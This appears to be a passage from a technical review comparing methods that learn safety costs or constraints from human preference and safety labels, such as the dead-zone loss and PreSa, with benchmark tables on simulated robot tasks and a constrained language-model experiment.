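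In a simulated navigation task, the true penalty was 10 for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. Without margins, the method identified both regions as constraints but underestimated the red region's penalty. Margins tuned to a ratio of four brought the penalties much closer to the true values. The ratio came from the task's true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can estimate it.

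In two other tasks, the method had to find the position beyond which a simulated animal incurred a penalty. Its mean squared errors were 0.07 and 0.20, compared with 69.7 and 103.4 for an earlier method that learns from demonstrations. It was also about six to seven times faster, because it doesn't train a new policy for each candidate constraint. But it learned from trips already sorted into 100 good and 100 bad, while the earlier method received 200 good trips, some of which violated the constraint.

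### A dead zone for unsafe trips

Li and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons and change the loss for safety labels. For an unsafe trip, they replace $\hat{C}$ with $\hat{C}-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a positive number they call a dead zone. With $\delta$ = 1, the predicted probability that a trip with a learned cost of 1 is unsafe becomes 0.50 instead of 0.73, so training pushes the cost of an unsafe trip like this up almost twice as hard. This is mathematically the same kind of margin that Papadimitriou and Brown use, applied to the comparison between an unsafe trip and the imaginary one at the limit.

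They prove that the dead zone always raises the learned costs of unsafe trips if training starts from the same values and adjusts each trip's cost separately. More of the distribution then lies above any given positive cost, which they call a heavier tail.

The proof doesn't establish that the tail is heavy enough. The update rule also implies that the dead zone raises a trip's cost by at most $\delta$, and that the increase approaches $\delta$ as training continues. In the setting of the proof, a slightly unsafe trip and a disastrous one eventually move up by almost the same amount. With the ten trips above, a dead zone of 1 would raise the worst learned cost from 3 to at most 4 and the average from −0.6 to at most −0.5, so the average would still have the wrong sign. Actual training uses a neural network and several losses at once, so the dead zone's effect on the tail could be larger or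 smaller.

The full method also adds a term to the loss that encourages learned costs to vary. Li and colleagues show that more variation raises the upper bound on the size of the policy's updates, although this doesn't guarantee larger updates. The method also includes a second round of labelling while the policy trains. If raters label 30% of recent trips unsafe and the model predicts 20%, the algorithm increases $\delta$. This corrects how often the model predicts violations but doesn't directly correct their predicted severity. In the ten-trip example, raters label one trip unsafe and the model also predicts one in ten, so $\delta$ wouldn't change.

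Training also provably converges, under standard assumptions, to a policy that is locally optimal under the learned constraint. Whether that policy stays within the true limit depends on the cost model.

### Benchmark results for the dead zone

The main tests use six simulated robot tasks. In three, a robot runs as fast as it can and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. In the other three, it moves around a floor and incurs a cost of 1 for every collision. A program labelled the trips using the true costs, and every method that learned its costs could use up to 20,000 queries. The Bradley-Terry baseline is a version of Safe RLHF adapted to these tasks. The table gives the true cost and total reward of each final policy, averaged over five runs.

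| Task | Cost limit | Trained on true costs: cost / reward | Dead zone: cost / reward | Bradley-Terry: cost / reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 / 2,619 | 4.66 / 2,367 | 5.58 / 2,494 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 / 3,057 | 4.62 / 2,659 | 4.91 / 2,807 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 / 5,876 | 4.85 / 5,247 | 5.89 / 5,948 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 / 23.50 | 18.50 / 23.41 | 26.97 / 24.26 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 / 4.77 | 34.86 / 3.20 | 41.85 / 4.09 |
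| Button | 40 | 38.25 / 8.96 | 37.51 / 8.73 | 50.78 / 9.01 |

The dead-zone method stayed within the limit on all six tasks, while the Bradley-Terry baseline exceeded it on five. The baseline also collected more reward on every task, including Walker2d, the one task where it stayed within the limit. On the running tasks where it exceeded the limit, it did so by less than the variation between runs. The main evidence for the dead zone comes from Goal, Push and Button, where the baseline exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%.

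The baseline's policies appeared safe when judged by their learned costs. On Goal, the Bradley-Terry policy had an average learned cost of 0.12, almost exactly at the learned limit of 0, but its true cost was 27 against a limit of 20. Prediction accuracy did not reveal the problem either. On Button, the baseline's cost model was slightly more accurate than the dead-zone model (82% versus 80%), but its policy exceeded the limit by more than 10.

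Without the second round of labelling, the dead zone was not enough to keep the method's costs within the limit on Goal (22.7) or Push (37.5). When Li and colleagues set the limit to 20 on every task, the method also went slightly over on two, with costs of 20.25 and 20.66.

As a simpler remedy, they trained the Bradley-Terry baseline with a stricter limit. This lowered its cost but gave a worse trade-off between cost and reward on Goal. They add that developers couldn't choose the stricter limit in practice, because the true limit exists only in the raters' labels. However, a developer could adjust an offset using fresh safety labels, much as the dead-zone method adjusts $\delta$, and this would be a more demanding baseline.

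The labels in all these tasks were free of errors, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A human rater who mislabels a safe trip as unsafe would raise its learned cost, and the dead zone would raise it more than the standard loss does.

### Combining regret with safety labels

Gong and colleagues combine both departures from standard practice in one method, PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment). Raters say which of two clips does the task better and whether each clip is safe, but don't compare clips by cost. PreSa then learns a policy directly, without a reward model or a cost model. The researchers argue that errors in these two models are tolerable when a language model makes one decision per prompt, but add up over the many steps of a control task.

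For the comparisons, PreSa uses contrastive preference learning, which scores a clip by its regret and keeps the logistic curve. For the safety labels, it gives each clip the score

$$\psi(\text{clip}) = \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a policy that imitates all the recorded clips and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The score is high if the new policy makes the clip's actions more likely than the imitating policy does. Write $z$ for the average score over the data, and $y$ for the label, which is 1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one. PreSa interprets

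$$p = \text{logistic}\left(y\,(\psi - z)\right)$$

as the probability that the policy classifies the clip correctly. It then solves

$$\min_\pi\ \text{preference loss} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{average } p \ge p_{\min}$$

with a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts the balance between the two parts.

For one group of tasks, Gong and colleagues set $p_{\min}$ to 0.95 and $\beta$ to 1, without discounting. A safe clip reaches 0.95 when $\psi - z$ is 2.94. If $z$ is 0, the new policy must make a safe clip's sequence of actions 19 times as likely as the imitating policy does, and an unsafe clip's sequence one-nineteenth as likely.

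This condition doesn't limit expected cost, because $d$ never appears in it and the limit enters only through the raters' idea of what is safe. The condition also applies to an average, so nine clips with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.10 satisfy a minimum of 0.90, even if the tenth clip shows a serious accident.

Gong and colleagues prove that the average $p$ on the training clips is close to the average on new clips from the same source, with an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. They conclude that a policy that looks safe on the data will stay safe in use. But a new policy may reach situations that the recordings don't contain, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

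PreSa was tested on 38 simulated tasks from three collections, using 10,000 pairs of clips per task. A program labelled each clip safe or unsafe by comparing its cost with a limit scaled to the clip's length. A limit of 20 over 1,000 steps, for example, becomes 1.28 over 64 steps, so a clip with two collisions counts as unsafe even if the rest of the trip has none. The table shows how many tasks each method completed within the cost limit and its average reward in each collection, where higher is better.

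| Method | Tasks within the limit | SafetyGym reward | BulletGym reward | MetaDrive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 31 of 38 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Safe RLHF variant | 12 of 38 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Imitating safe clips | 21 of 38 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Imitating safe full trips | 31 of 38 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

PreSa was much safer than the Safe RLHF variant but earned less reward. Its failures included two SafetyGym tasks where its cost was more than four times the limit, which raised its average cost in that collection to 1.23 times the limit. Imitating only the safe full trajectories worked on as many tasks as PreSa and earned more reward in two of the three collections. This method had the advantage of using the true costs to decide which trajectories were safe, but it is a very simple baseline.

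The simulated raters in these experiments preferred the clip with more total reward, so the experiments don't test whether raters judge by regret. Gong and colleagues justify using total reward by saying that, when rewards are frequent, optimal advantages are a reshaped version of the reward and lead to the same optimal policy. Rewards and advantages can still rank individual clips differently, so PreSa learned from labels that didn't quite fit its preference model.

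On the eight BulletGym tasks, the method's average cost fell as it received more feedback, from twice the limit with 100 pairs of clips to 9% over with 500 and 16% under with 2,000. Flipping 10% of the safety labels left it within the limit on all four tasks tested, but flipping 30% took it over on two. Discarding every pair in which the preferred clip was unsafe also made the policies less safe. An unsafe clip, such as one of fast, dangerous driving, can still contain useful information about how to reach the goal.

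In a smaller experiment, people rated clips of simulated cars at an intersection and in a U-turn. In separate sessions, they said which clip did the task better, whether each clip was safe, and which clip was better overall. Human evaluators then judged other clips, taken from the finished policies, without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Safe at the intersection | Safe in the U-turn |
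|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% |
| Contrastive preference learning on overall preferences | 80% | 73% |
| Safe RLHF variant | 70% | 55% |

The evaluators also rated PreSa highest at completing both tasks. The comparison with overall preferences suggests that asking separately about performance and safety helps, although PreSa also received more answers per pair. The samples were small, with ten trips from each of three training runs, so the difference between 87% and 80% is about two trips. The raters' choices were real rather than simulated, but the researchers didn't test whether regret explained those choices better than total reward did.

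### Two sets of preferences for a language model

For single responses from a language model, regret and reward predict the same choices, so the remaining questions are how to set the limit and how to keep to it. In what they call a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues tested their dead zone on a one-billion-parameter language model, using the human judgments collected for Safe RLHF and another language model to evaluate the results. The dead-zone method had a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and the two were almost equal for helpfulness, at 80.7% and 79.4%.

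Latham and Moharrami study a more general version in which comparisons come from two sources. These might be the main users and a group that needs protection, or two criteria such as safety and helpfulness. Both sources follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. The goal is to maximise the average of $r_1$, minus a penalty for straying from a reference model, while keeping the average of $r_2$ above a floor. For any multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy is

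$$\pi_\lambda(a|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1(x,a)+\lambda\,r_2(x,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the response and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This reduces the whole problem to finding one number.

Suppose a prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference model. Response A is worth 2 to the main users and 0 to the protected group, and response B is worth 0 to the main users and 1 to the protected group. With $\eta$ = 1 and $\lambda$ = 0, the policy chooses B 12% of the time, so the protected group's average is 0.12. If the floor is 0.5, $\lambda$ must rise to 2, where the policy chooses each response half the time. The algorithm can find this value by bisection because the average of $r_2$ never falls as $\lambda$ rises.

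Because the rewards are estimates, a policy that meets the floor under the estimates may miss it under the true rewards. Latham and Moharrami prove that, with high probability, the shortfall is at most the error in the estimate of $r_2$ plus a term that shrinks as the algorithm takes more steps. A cautious version raises the floor by the estimated error, so that the true average meets the original floor. If it can't find a policy that meets the higher floor, it stops without returning one. None of the benchmark methods above has such a guarantee about the true limit.

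The guarantee requires that both sources really follow the Bradley-Terry model and that each reward is a weighted sum of known features. It can also be extremely weak. In its simple form, the error bound contains the factor

$$2 + e^{2B} + e^{-2B}$$

where $B$ is an upper bound on the size of the rewards. The factor is about 9.5 when $B$ is 1 and 22,000 when $B$ is 5. It grows so fast because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps, where even a big change in reward barely affects people's choices. In Latham and Moharrami's own experiment, the longest vector of fitted weights had a length of about 116. Using that as $B$ gives a factor of around $10^{100}$, and the bound then says nothing useful.

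That experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons from a dataset that records separately which response is safer and which is more helpful. It reversed the usual roles by maximising safety with a floor on helpfulness. The policy only had to choose between two recorded responses to each prompt. The floor was 70% of the way from the reference policy's helpfulness score to the highest score available. On the training data, the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60 and the helpfulness score from −0.89 to −0.65, just short of the floor. On about 7,000 test examples, helpfulness was slightly above the floor.

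All of these scores come from the fitted reward models, so they show that the algorithm can meet its own target. Latham and Moharrami say that the scores don't measure people's true welfare and that the floor is not externally calibrated. Their guarantee also covers only the average over prompts, so a policy can satisfy it while treating the protected group badly on some prompts.
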